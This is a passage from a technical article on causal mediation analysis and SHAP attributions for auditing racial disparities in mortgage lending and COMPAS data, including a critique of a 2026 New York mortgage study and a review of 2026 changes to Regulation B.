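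SHAP has the same problem if the analyst trains a model on these records in order to study the lender. With enough data, the model will learn the four refusal rates in the table. Group contrasts of its marginal SHAP scores then describe the model correctly and the lender wrongly:

| | Race | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the lender's decisions | 4 | 8 |
| Mediation formulas, from the records | 0 | 12 |
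| Marginal SHAP contrasts, trained model | −1 | 13 |

The mediation formula would instead overestimate the direct effect if the hidden variable raised debt but lowered the risk of refusal, as having a wealthy co-signer might.

### Interventional effects

Natural effects give each person the debt that he or she would have had under the other value of A. Interventional effects replace this with a random draw from a group. Let G_a be a level of debt drawn from applicants with A = a and the same background variables. Then

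interventional direct effect = E[Y_{1,G_0}] − E[Y_{0,G_0}]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y_{1,G_1}] − E[Y_{1,G_0}]

In the loan example these are again 4 and 8 points.

According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, statisticians introduced these effects partly to handle cases where the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Income is such a cause if debt is the mediator. The natural direct effect combines the income a person would have with A = 1, which influences the lender, with the debt the same person would have with A = 0, which depends on their income with A = 0. No dataset contains both incomes for one person. Drawing the debt at random avoids this problem because the debt doesn't need to match the person's own income.

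The analyst still has to record income. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) and *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020) both assume that no unobserved variable confounds the relation between mediator and outcome. When confounders are missing from the data, the interventional effect is still well defined, but the analyst may be unable to estimate it. A study of Korean medical spending, *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, uses interventional effects without measurements of disease severity and describes their advantage there as "one of definition rather than of identification".

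With random draws, the two effects need not add up to the ordinary total effect, as *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) notes. The indirect effect can also be positive when race doesn't affect any applicant's outcome through debt. Suppose that race raises debt only for applicants to lenders that ignore debt, and that the analyst doesn't know who applied where. Giving random debts to everyone would then create an indirect effect that no real applicant experiences. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) discusses this possibility, including the view that such a complete split between applicants whose debt depends on race and applicants whose debt affects the lender's decision would be extremely unusual.

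### The New York mortgage study

Rajamanickam's March 2026 study applies interventional effects to mortgage lending and compares them with SHAP. It uses public Home Mortgage Disclosure Act records of 89,465 applications in New York State in 2022. All were for conventional home-purchase loans, and each ended in a loan or a refusal. The applicants were 82,721 non-Hispanic white people and 6,744 Black people.

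Lenders refused 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white ones. The groups also differed on all four mediators:

| Mediator (average) | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 79.0% | 86.7% |
| Income | $204,500 | $143,600 |
| Credit score, in fifths from 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 2.79 |

The background variables are the median income and minority population share of the applicant's census tract. Rajamanickam ran the estimator on a stratified random sample of 30,000 applications. The estimator combines a model of refusal with models of how race relates to the mediators and the neighborhood. Each model makes predictions only for applications it wasn't trained on, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

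| Effect of race on refusal | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Total | 7.9 | not given |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, apart from rounding. The total is a little larger than the raw gap of 7.5 points in the full data, and the paper doesn't explain why. About 77% of the total, or 6.1 points, is indirect. Rajamanickam attributes 2.4 of these points to the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to credit scores, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the loan-to-value ratio. These four figures come from a simpler method that multiplies two coefficients for each mediator and scales the results to add up to 6.1. They are rough at best, because income affects the debt-to-income ratio and the method treats the two as separate paths.

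### Does the method allow hidden causes?

The study's main theoretical claim is that its estimates remain valid even when unrecorded variables affect both the mediators and the lender's decision. It assumes only that race shares no hidden cause with the mediators or the outcome once neighborhood is accounted for, and that both groups are present in every kind of neighborhood. If these assumptions were enough, they would remove the biggest obstacle to studying discrimination with public data.

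The proof doesn't establish the claim. It has to show that the average outcome when someone sets race to a and the mediator to m equals the refusal rate among applicants who actually have those values:

E[Y_{a,m} | A = a, W] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, W]

Here W stands for the neighborhood variables. The left side covers everyone with race a in that kind of neighborhood, and the right side covers only those whose mediator equals m. The two are equal if people with different levels of the mediator are otherwise alike, which a hidden cause prevents. The proof justifies the step by "consistency and positivity", but neither condition rules out hidden causes.

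The hardship example is a counterexample to the study's formula. Hardship is unrelated to race, so all the study's assumptions hold, but the formula gives zero when the interventional direct effect is 4 points.

Earlier work doesn't support the claim either. Rajamanickam credits the interventional framework to a paper by Iván Díaz and Nima Hejazi and says the framework permits unmeasured causes of the mediator and the outcome. But their *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions* (2019) explicitly excludes common causes of the mediator and the outcome that the exposure affects, and attributes interventional effects to earlier authors.

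The paper reports an E-value of 1.68 as a check on hidden confounding, meaning that a hidden variable could explain away the direct effect if it were associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68 each. Rajamanickam regards values well above 2 as robust and concedes that this one is modest. For the lower end of the interval, 0.1 points, the same formula gives only about 1.1. The E-value also depends on the wrong association, the one between the hidden variable and race before adjusting for the mediators. In the hardship example, that association is zero, yet hardship conceals the whole direct effect.

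### Is 1.9 points a lower bound?

Rajamanickam also argues that the natural direct effect must be at least as large as the interventional one, and that 1.9 points is therefore a conservative estimate of direct discrimination. Rajamanickam assumes that worse finances never reduce anyone's risk of refusal. The argument first replaces each person's mediator with an average, then replaces the average with random draws. The first step requires the risk of refusal to curve upward as finances worsen and the second requires it to curve downward, but the assumption guarantees neither.

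The inequality can fail. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of applicant that the records don't distinguish. With A = 0, the first kind would have high debt and the second kind would not. With A = 1, everyone would have high debt. The lender adds 20 points for race, but only for the second kind of applicant and only if debt is high. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps the second kind's debt low. The interventional direct effect is 5 points because random draws give high debt to half of the second kind. The interventional effect was supposed to be a lower bound on the natural effect, but it is larger, even though higher debt never helps anyone.

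A more practical objection is that the direct effect includes every path that bypasses the four mediators. If Black applicants have smaller savings because of differences in inherited wealth, and lenders look at savings, the resulting refusals count toward the direct effect, even though these refusals would not show that a lender treated applicants with the same finances differently.

### Credit scores and the estimator

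The records contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam imputed them, using the interest rate for applicants who got a loan and the lender's stated reason for refusing those who didn't. He then treated the imputed scores as a cause of the lender's decision.

This is circular, because the decision determines how he calculates the score. If a refusal for poor credit history puts an applicant in the bottom fifth, low scores will predict refusal even if the lender's stated reason was only a pretext. The lender also sets the interest rate. If it charged Black borrowers more than equally creditworthy white ones, the Black borrowers' imputed scores would fall, and the lender's discrimination would appear as a difference in credit.

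The imputation error could bias the indirect effect in either direction, because the error depends on the outcome. Rajamanickam calls it "classical" and expects it to bias the indirect effect toward zero, but classical error is unrelated to the outcome.

Another problem is that the study treats the neighborhood variables as coming before race, although race influences where people live because of segregation. Black applicants' census tracts had an average minority share of 57.7%, compared with 27.2% for white applicants. Rajamanickam acknowledges that counting the neighborhood as a mediator would raise the indirect effect and lower the direct one.

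The published formula for the estimator also appears to contain a sign error. The estimator is supposed to correct a model's predictions using a weighted average of the model's errors, but the formula applies the corrections in the wrong direction. If the model put every Black applicant's risk 1 point too low, the formula would subtract another point instead of adding one. The software may use the correct sign, in which case the estimates would be unaffected.

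### The SHAP figure of 0.8

To compare this with SHAP, Rajamanickam trained a gradient-boosted classifier, a model made of many small decision trees, to predict refusal from race, the mediators and the neighborhood. SHAP attributed 0.8 points to race, less than half the estimated direct effect. He concludes that SHAP understates the direct effect because it conditions on the mediators.

The difference may not be real. The interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so 0.8 lies well inside it.

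Conditioning on the mediators can't explain the difference either, because the mediation analysis also conditions on them. Its estimated direct effect of 1.9 points comes from comparing Black and white applicants with the same debt, income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio. If conditioning removed part of the direct effect from the SHAP figure, it would remove the same part from this estimate.

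It is also unclear what the 0.8 points measure. The paper doesn't say which version of SHAP produced them or how the scores for many applicants became one number. Black applicants make up 7.5% of the data, so the choice of summary matters a great deal. If the classifier were additive and the scores were marginal, 0.8 points could correspond to any of these effects:

| If 0.8 is | Effect of race on the classifier's output |
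|---|---|
| The difference between the groups' average scores | 0.8 points |
| The average score of Black applicants | 0.9 points |
| The mean absolute score of all applicants | 5.7 points |

Analysts usually use the mean absolute SHAP score. If Rajamanickam did too, the direct effect implied by SHAP is three times as large as the mediation estimate, and the conclusion that SHAP understates the effect would be backwards.

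A low marginal SHAP score for race can't show that the paths through debt, income and credit are unimportant. This part of the comparison is correct, but it follows from how the scores work and can be proved without the mortgage data.

### What remains of the mortgage estimates

The estimates are still useful as a description, like Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions. Most of the gap in refusals is associated with differences in recorded finances and imputed credit scores, and about 2 percentage points are not. Even this description depends on the imputed scores, so it helps to compare it with research that had real ones.

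In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential data from the same reporting system for 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Black applicants' average credit score was over 40 points lower. After controlling for credit scores, debt, loan-to-value ratios and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the researchers found that a gap of 2 percentage points in refusal rates remained. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 percentage points.

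This is very close to Rajamanickam's 1.9 points. Rajamanickam concludes that the figure is too low, but Bhutta and colleagues think 2 points overstates unequal treatment, because lenders know things about applicants that the data don't show.

Bhutta and colleagues' evidence comes partly from the automated systems, which are not allowed to use race or proxies for it such as neighborhood. The systems still recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded finances. Some other difference between the groups, such as cash reserves, must therefore have affected the recommendations. Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each lender was with white applicants. The unexplained racial gap was larger at strict lenders and close to zero at the most lenient ones. One would expect this pattern if Black applicants had more unrecorded risk factors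 and strict lenders gave those factors more weight. The pattern doesn't rule out discrimination by strict lenders, but it makes the remaining gap hard to treat as a minimum estimate of discrimination.

Not all researchers regard the remaining gap as minor. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) examines nearly all US mortgage applications and finds that disparities in approval and pricing shrink after controlling for creditworthiness but remain economically meaningful.

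### Adding spurious effects

Rajamanickam divides the gap into two parts, which leaves no place for differences that race didn't cause. Zhang and Bareinboim's framework has a third part, the spurious effect, for differences that come from common causes of race and the outcome. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) develop the framework into a general method for auditing decisions. They argue that an analyst can't separate the mechanisms behind a disparity with statistical measures of fairness alone, even with unlimited data, and so has to make causal assumptions.

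The framework sorts variables into four kinds: the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, mediators M and confounders Z. Let r(a, m, z) be the refusal rate for applicants with those values. If there are no hidden common causes, Zhang and Bareinboim show that the three effects are

direct = Σ [ r(1, m, z) − r(0, m, z) ] P(m | 0, z) P(z | a)

indirect = Σ r(0, m, z) [ P(m | 1, z) − P(m | 0, z) ] P(z | a)

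spurious = Σ r(0, m, z) P(m | 0, z) [ P(z | 1) − P(z | 0) ]

The sums run over all values of m and z, and a in P(z | a) is the group the analyst is asking about. For linear models, the three effects add up to the group gap. In general, they do so only if the analyst measures the direct effect in reverse, from A = 1 to A = 0, and changes its sign.

Suppose half of the racial difference in debt in the loan example comes from the region where applicants' families live. The region is poor for 75% of applicants with A = 1 and 25% of the others. The chance of high debt is 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.4Z, where Z is 1 for a poor region, so the two groups' rates of high debt are still 60% and 20%. The formulas give 4 points for each of the three effects. An analyst who hadn't recorded the region would find a direct effect of 4 points and an indirect effect of 8, and would attribute to race 4 points that changing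 race would not alter.

Dividing the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts helps predict what a remedy would achieve. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the group gap is 35.2 points. Eliminating direct discrimination would leave 27.7 points and eliminating the indirect path would leave 30.6, but eliminating the spurious path would leave only 12.1.

SHAP has no equivalent of the spurious effect, because efficiency forces it to divide the whole gap among the features.

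### Three analyses of the same defendants

The framework is only as good as its causal graph, and researchers have drawn quite different graphs for the same data. COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published data on its scores, and these have since become a standard test for fairness methods. Three recent studies divide racial gaps in these data as follows, in percentage points:

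| Study | Outcome | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan | A new model's prediction of reoffending | 32.6 | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| Rho and colleagues | A COMPAS score above 5 | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Fernandes Machado and colleagues | Reoffending within two years | 8 | 2 | 6 | none |

The gaps themselves differ because the studies examine different outcomes and compare different groups. The divisions differ largely because of the graphs.

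Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* treats age and sex as confounders, so any racial difference that comes from age counts as spurious. The sequential-transport study treats age as a mediator, so the same difference counts as indirect. Neither choice fits well, because the racial groups in the data differ in age even though race doesn't change a person's age and age doesn't determine their race.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) tried to rely less on judgment by using an algorithm to infer possible graphs from patterns of statistical independence. They then ruled out some links on general grounds. Their final graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction, and only hidden common causes can explain any association between the two.

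Hidden causes can make the effects impossible to determine exactly, so the researchers report ranges. They sample thousands of causal models that fit the data, giving each hidden cause a limited number of states. They prove that this number is enough to represent any effect of interest. Each range covers the middle 95% of the sampled values. The range was narrow for race but often too wide to be useful elsewhere. For the indirect effect of sex, for instance, it was −6 to 17 points.

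Rho and colleagues argue that a wholly spurious gap is not necessarily fair. In their view, a spurious path can still be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output and nobody knows all the variables on the path, which could include the defendant's zip code.

### Sequential transport

*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026), the third study in the table, estimates direct and indirect effects for each person. Mediation formulas give only group averages. To find the effects for one person, the analyst needs to know what that person's mediators would have been if their race were different. Sequential transport estimates these values by keeping the person's rank. For example, a Black applicant whose debt ratio is higher than that of 80% of Black applicants would be given the ratio that is higher than that of 80% of white applicants.

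With several mediators, the method follows the causal graph. For a non-white defendant in the COMPAS data, it works like this:

1. Replace the defendant's age with the age of the same rank among white defendants.
2. Find how the defendant's number of prior offenses ranks among non-white defendants of the same age. Replace it with the number of the same rank among white defendants of the new age.
3. Do the same for the seriousness of the charge, using the new values of its causes. Because this variable has categories instead of numbers, the method works with the probability of each category.
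4. Predict reoffending with two models, one trained on each group. The indirect part is the change in the non-white group's model when the new mediators replace the old ones. The direct part is the further change from switching to the white group's model.

Moving the mediators one at a time keeps them consistent with one another, so a defendant given a new age doesn't keep a criminal record that would be implausible at that age.

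When the relations are linear and the noise is normally distributed, the method gives the same answer as ordinary mediation analysis. In 200 simulated datasets with more complicated relations, its estimates were similar on average to those of other transport methods and varied slightly less.

On the COMPAS data the methods disagreed. These are the average changes in the rate of reoffending, in percentage points, when the comparison moves from non-white to white defendants:

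| Method | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mediation analysis | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Quantile regression (fairadapt) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Neural networks (normalizing flows) | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Transport of all mediators at once | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| The same, with a smoothing penalty | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Sequential transport | −6 | −2 | −8 |

Every method used the same defendants, but their estimates of the indirect part range from a reduction of 9 points to an increase of 4. Fernandes Machado and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier findings that most of the difference comes from the mediators. But nobody knows the true division, so the table can't show which method is right.

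The data also can't confirm the assumption that a person keeps their rank, and hidden causes of the mediators and the outcome remain a problem. Fernandes Machado and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured effects of race. They describe their figures as a way to divide the difference between the two groups along the paths of an assumed graph.

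## What feature attribution can show in a discrimination assessment

Many lenders leave race out of their models, so the marginal SHAP score for race is zero. A gap between racial groups usually remains, and the auditor has to work out how the other inputs produce it and whether the lender may use them.

### A lending model without race

Suppose the lender in the loan example refits its model on debt alone. Three quarters of the applicants with high debt have A = 1 and an original prediction of 29%. The rest have A = 0 and an original prediction of 25%. Because the new model uses only debt, it predicts the average, 28%, for all of them. For low debt, the same averaging gives 6.3%. High debt is 40 points more common when A = 1, so the gap between the groups' average predictions is 0.4 × (28 − 6.3) = 8.7 points, compared with 12 points for the original model.

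Dropping race removes only 3.3 points of the gap, although the direct effect of race was 4 points. The penalty for high debt rises from 20 points to 21.7 because high debt is now also a clue to the applicant's race, and this increase adds 0.7 points to the gap.

The lender could avoid this by training the model with race and then averaging its output over the two race codes, weighted by each group's share of applicants:

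| Model | Low debt | High debt | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and debt | 5% or 9% | 25% or 29% | 12 |
| Refitted on debt alone | 6.3% | 28% | 8.7 |
| First model, averaged over race | 7% | 27% | 8 |

An auditor can still include race as a feature when explaining the refitted model. Marginal SHAP then gives race a group contrast of zero and debt the whole 8.7 points. Conditional SHAP gives each of them 4.3 points, because race gets credit when it is revealed before debt and none when it is revealed after. Race's 4.3 points show that predictions vary with race, which the group gap already showed.

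Neither version separates the 0.7 points from the other 8. To separate them, the auditor has to compare the refitted model with one that was given race. The marginal score for high debt is 12 points in the original model and 13 in the refitted one. This comparison requires data on applicants' race, which a lender may not have. *12 CFR Part 1002*, a page of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists limits on collecting certain protected information as a topic of Regulation B, the main US rule on credit discrimination.

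### When fairness methods shift influence to other features

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) calls this kind of shift induced discrimination. In its example, a clerk sets interest rates by salary and race and ignores zip code. Salary is unrelated to race, but zip code is correlated with it. If an analyst trains a model on the clerk's decisions without race, zip code gets a weight proportional to its correlation with race. With standardized features and a correlation of 0.5, it gets half the weight that race had. The new model resembles redlining, in which banks refused loans to members of racial groups based on where they lived.

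Their definitions combine causal effects with legal judgments. Direct discrimination is an unlawful influence of the protected attribute on decisions when the other features stay fixed. Indirect discrimination is the influence of another feature whose relationship with the protected attribute is unfair, meaning that the law does not accept it. Induced discrimination occurs when a new decision process changes the influence of a feature associated with the protected attribute.

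They measure influence with marginal SHAP and with the marginal direct effect. In the notation of the loan example, the latter is

marginal direct effect = E[ f(1, M) ] − E[ f(0, M) ]

where M comes from all applicants. The result is 4 points here, the same as the natural direct effect. If the model also contained the term 0.10AM, the marginal direct effect would be 8 points and the natural direct effect 6, because high debt is more common among all applicants than among those with A = 0. Grabowicz and colleagues prefer their measure because it doesn't depend on whether race affects debt. It equals the group contrast for race under marginal SHAP when race comes first.

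They tested several fair-learning methods, all with logistic regression. In one simulation, the outcome depends equally on two features and the protected attribute, and they gradually raise the correlation between the first feature and the attribute. When they drop the attribute, the first feature's influence grows with the correlation. Averaging the full model over the attribute, as in the last row of the table above, keeps that influence steady and produces a smaller group gap than dropping the attribute.

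A second simulation contains no discrimination. Only the second feature affects the outcome, and it is correlated with the protected attribute. Methods that limit the group gap use the irrelevant first feature to offset the gap that the second feature creates. Two other methods, reweighing and calibrated equalized odds, use the protected attribute to offset the gap. Grabowicz and colleagues call this reverse discrimination.

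They also used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute, and German credit and US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The averaged model gave the protected attribute no influence, and the two features most correlated with it had about the same influence as in the full model. Most of the other methods produced smaller group gaps than the averaged model, but they were less accurate and either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of a correlated feature. The researchers removed 500 favorable outcomes for African-American defendants from the COMPAS data to make the bias clearer, so the COMPAS result doesn't describe the original data.

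These experiments show that SHAP can detect when a model starts to rely more on a feature. To call that change discrimination, one also has to assume that the full model used the feature properly. Someone who objects to the role of debt in lending would welcome a method that reduces that role, but the reduction would count as a distortion under Grabowicz and colleagues' measure.

### Resolving variables and proxies

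Which influences are acceptable is a separate question. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) represent the answer in the causal graph with resolving variables, which the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". They discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher than men's. Department is a resolving variable if applicants' choice of department is an acceptable reason for the difference.

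A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. In the original loan example, if we treat debt as a resolving variable, only the direct arrow from race is unresolved, and it accounts for 4 points. Otherwise, the path through debt is also unresolved, and the two paths together account for 12 points.

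A proxy is a variable that depends on the protected attribute and should not affect the prediction. Examples are an applicant's name and the language spoken at home. Kilbertus and colleagues call a model free of proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy would not change the distribution of its predictions.

A SHAP score of zero for a proxy doesn't establish that a model is free of proxy discrimination. Suppose the proxy is living in a certain neighborhood, which raises an applicant's chance of high debt by 30 percentage points, and the model adds 20 points for high debt. Living there then raises the average prediction by 6 points, even if the model doesn't use the neighborhood and its marginal score is therefore zero. To cancel this effect, the lender would have to add the neighborhood to the model and subtract 6 points for people who live there. The neighborhood would then have nonzero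 marginal scores, but the model would not discriminate by proxy. Leaving the proxy out prevents proxy discrimination only if the proxy doesn't affect any of the model's inputs.

The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" also imply different starting points. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from race is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, while under the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. For example, an auditor who hasn't classified savings as either would object to an effect of race through savings under the skeptic viewpoint but accept it under the benevolent one.

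### Revealing department before gender

Frye and colleagues use asymmetric Shapley values to turn the idea of a resolving variable into a test. They reverse the cause-first order by revealing the resolving variables before the protected attribute.

In two simulated sets of college applications, men and women are equal in number and have the same distribution of test scores. In the fair data, admission depends on the test score and the department, and most women apply to the more competitive department. The college admits 62% of men and 38% of women. In the unfair data, a referral also helps. Two thirds of men have one, compared with a third of women, and the data doesn't include referrals. The college admits 64% of men and 36% of women, so the overall rates barely distinguish the two cases.

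Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset, with gender, department and test score as inputs. When they revealed department before gender, the attribution score for gender vanished in the fair data but not in the unfair data. In the unfair data, gender still helps to predict admission within a department because it is correlated with whether the applicant had a referral.

The formula in their appendix doesn't match this description. It gives the chance of admission in the fair data as

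sigmoid(test score + 2 × department − 1)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and department is 1 for the one that 80% of women and 20% of men choose. This makes that department the easier one to enter. The college would admit about 62% of women and 38% of men, the reverse of the published figures. The department term probably has the wrong sign. The error doesn't undermine the result for the fair data, because gender adds nothing once department is known, whichever department is more competitive.

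Unlike marginal SHAP, the test can detect unfair treatment by a model that doesn't have the protected attribute as an input. If a lender's model uses debt and zip code, and debt is the resolving variable, race can get credit for what it reveals about zip code. But Frye and colleagues' weights also allow orders in which zip code comes before race. Of the three orders that put debt before race, only one puts race before zip code, so race gets a third of the credit. To give race all of the credit, an auditor can reveal the resolving variables first, then race, then everything else.

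The size of the score is also a poor guide to the size of the direct effect. In the original loan example, revealing debt first gives race a group contrast of 3.3 points, although its direct effect is 4. If 95% of applicants with A = 1 had high debt, compared with 5% of the others, the contrast would fall to about 0.8 points, even though the direct effect would still be 4. An applicant's debt would then nearly reveal their race, so learning their race after their debt would usually change the prediction very little.

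Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the features, predictions and outcomes can determine in general whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination, even if the resolving variables are already specified. Their proof uses two causal graphs that generate the same data, only one of which contains unresolved discrimination. Frye and colleagues' scores would be the same for both graphs, because they use the conditional value function, which depends only on that joint distribution. This contradicts Frye and colleagues' description of their method as "an unambiguous test for unfair discrimination".

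Hidden causes can also mislead an auditor who uses the test to study a lender's decisions. In the earlier example of an unrecorded hardship, the lender adds 4 points for race. A model trained on the lender's records, with debt revealed first, gives race a contrast of about −0.7 points, so the lender appears to penalize the other group slightly.

A more basic limitation is that the test does not examine why the resolving variable differs between groups. If staff had steered women away from the less competitive department, the score for gender would still be zero in the fair data, because the test does not attribute differences in department to gender. Similarly, the lender might have caused the difference in debt itself, for instance by charging Black borrowers higher interest. In the model refitted on debt alone, race would still score zero once debt was known. The test would also miss the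 0.7 points that arise because debt helps predict race.

### Whether a mediator is a legitimate ground

No version of SHAP can determine whether debt should count as a resolving variable. Marginal scores depend only on the model and the distribution of its inputs. They would be the same whether debt predicted default very well or didn't predict it at all and the lender had merely copied its past decisions. An auditor needs data on repayment to tell these cases apart.

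Even good evidence that debt predicts default does not settle whether it is fair for a lender to use debt, because debt may result from discrimination by employers or other lenders. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which contains a version of Kilbertus and colleagues' paper, describes the labeling of variables as "deliberate judgment calls about the fairness of causal influences".

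Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the protected attribute's influence from a feature that discrimination has affected before using that feature. In their example, employers pay one racial group less for the same skills, so a bank should correct applicants' salaries before it sets interest rates. One version of the correction removes only the average effect of race and keeps whatever is specific to the applicant. In the loan example, it would replace debt, M, with M − 0.4(A − 0.5). Applying the averaged model to the corrected debt gives 0.11 + 0.20M − 0.08A, and the group gap disappears.

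But the corrected model uses race. An applicant with A = 1 and high debt gets a prediction of 23%, while one with A = 0 and the same debt gets 31%. Marginal SHAP gives race a contrast of −8 points and debt a contrast of 8. An auditor who regards debt as a legitimate ground would see an 8-point direct effect against applicants with A = 0, while one who regards the difference in debt as unjust would see an 8-point correction.

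The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose that the original model's predictions were each applicant's true risk of default. The additional squared error of the other models, in squared percentage points, would be:

| Model | Group gap | Marginal contrast of race | Additional squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and debt | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Refitted on debt alone | 8.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Averaged over race | 8 | 0 | 4 |
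| Averaged over race, with corrected debt | 0 | −8 | 36 |
| 15% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 116 |

The refitted model is the most accurate of those that don't use race, so a lender could defend the extra 0.7 points of the gap as a consequence of better prediction. Grabowicz and colleagues recognize the problem that a business could claim any feature that improves predictions is necessary.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much the error rises and the gap between groups falls when a predictor is trained without the direct, indirect or spurious effect of the protected attribute, or without several of these at once. The changes from removing an effect can depend on which others have already been removed, so they average over all six orders of removal. They prove that this average is a Shapley value in which the players are causal effects instead of features.

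In the table, averaging over race removes 4 points of the gap and adds 4 units of error. Correcting debt removes the remaining 8 points and adds another 32 units, a reduction of a quarter of a point per unit of error. These figures would help a court or regulator more than SHAP scores for debt, because they compare the lender's model with alternatives. They still don't determine how much accuracy a lender should give up.

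### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has traditionally distinguished two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination on a protected ground. Disparate impact comes from a practice that is neutral on its face but has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. A lender can defend against a claim of disparate impact by showing business necessity, for example that debt predicts default. The defense can fail if a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. According to Rajamanickam, lenders can't use it against a claim of disparate treatment.

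Contrary to what Rajamanickam argues, a direct effect of race does not imply disparate treatment or vice versa, and the same is true of indirect effects and disparate impact.

A lender might adopt a strict limit on debt because it expects the limit to exclude Black applicants. That is intentional discrimination, but Rajamanickam's scheme would classify it as disparate impact because race affects the lender's decisions only through debt. Conversely, a direct effect estimated from loan records can come from unrecorded differences in savings, even if the lender had no intent to treat applicants differently by race.

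Indirect effects do not match disparate impact any better. If a common cause accounts for the association between race and debt, race has no indirect effect, but a rule based on debt still refuses more applicants with A = 1. It refuses the same people as it would if race had caused the difference in debt. Under the traditional doctrine, a claim would depend on the rule's effects and the lender's justification for it, not on which causal graph was right. An indirect effect can also be large and lawful if the lender shows business necessity. Grabowicz and colleagues make a similar objection to causal definitions of indirect discrimination.

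A nonzero marginal contrast for race is still useful legal evidence when race is an input, because it shows that the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently. A contrast of zero doesn't rule out disparate treatment, because the lender may have chosen the other inputs for their racial effect.

### Credit law at the end of 2026

Rajamanickam wrote in March 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits both kinds of discrimination. On April 22 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" for disparate impact from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years the Act has been in effect, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed.

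The rule took effect on July 21. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the Act. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the rule (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

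States can set their own standards, and New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This could happen if a lender used something like the corrected-debt model, which closes the gap by giving applicants with the same debt different predictions according to race. But a lender can also reduce a gap without using race in its predictions, as the averaged model does.

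The 8.7-point contrast for debt in the refitted model would not by itself support a discrimination claim under the CFPB's reading of federal credit law, but it could support one under a state rule that recognizes disparate impact.

The April rule didn't change the notices lenders must give applicants they refuse. Regulation B entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and its official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is a reason not to use conditional SHAP for these notices. For an applicant with A = 1 and high debt, the refitted model's output is 13 points above average, and conditional SHAP would attribute 2.2 of those points to race, which the model doesn't use.

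Marginal SHAP fits the commentary better. One method the commentary accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For an additive scorecard, this method ranks factors in the same order as marginal SHAP. A lender that discriminates can still send a notice that correctly gives high debt as the reason, because the notice explains one refusal and doesn't compare groups.

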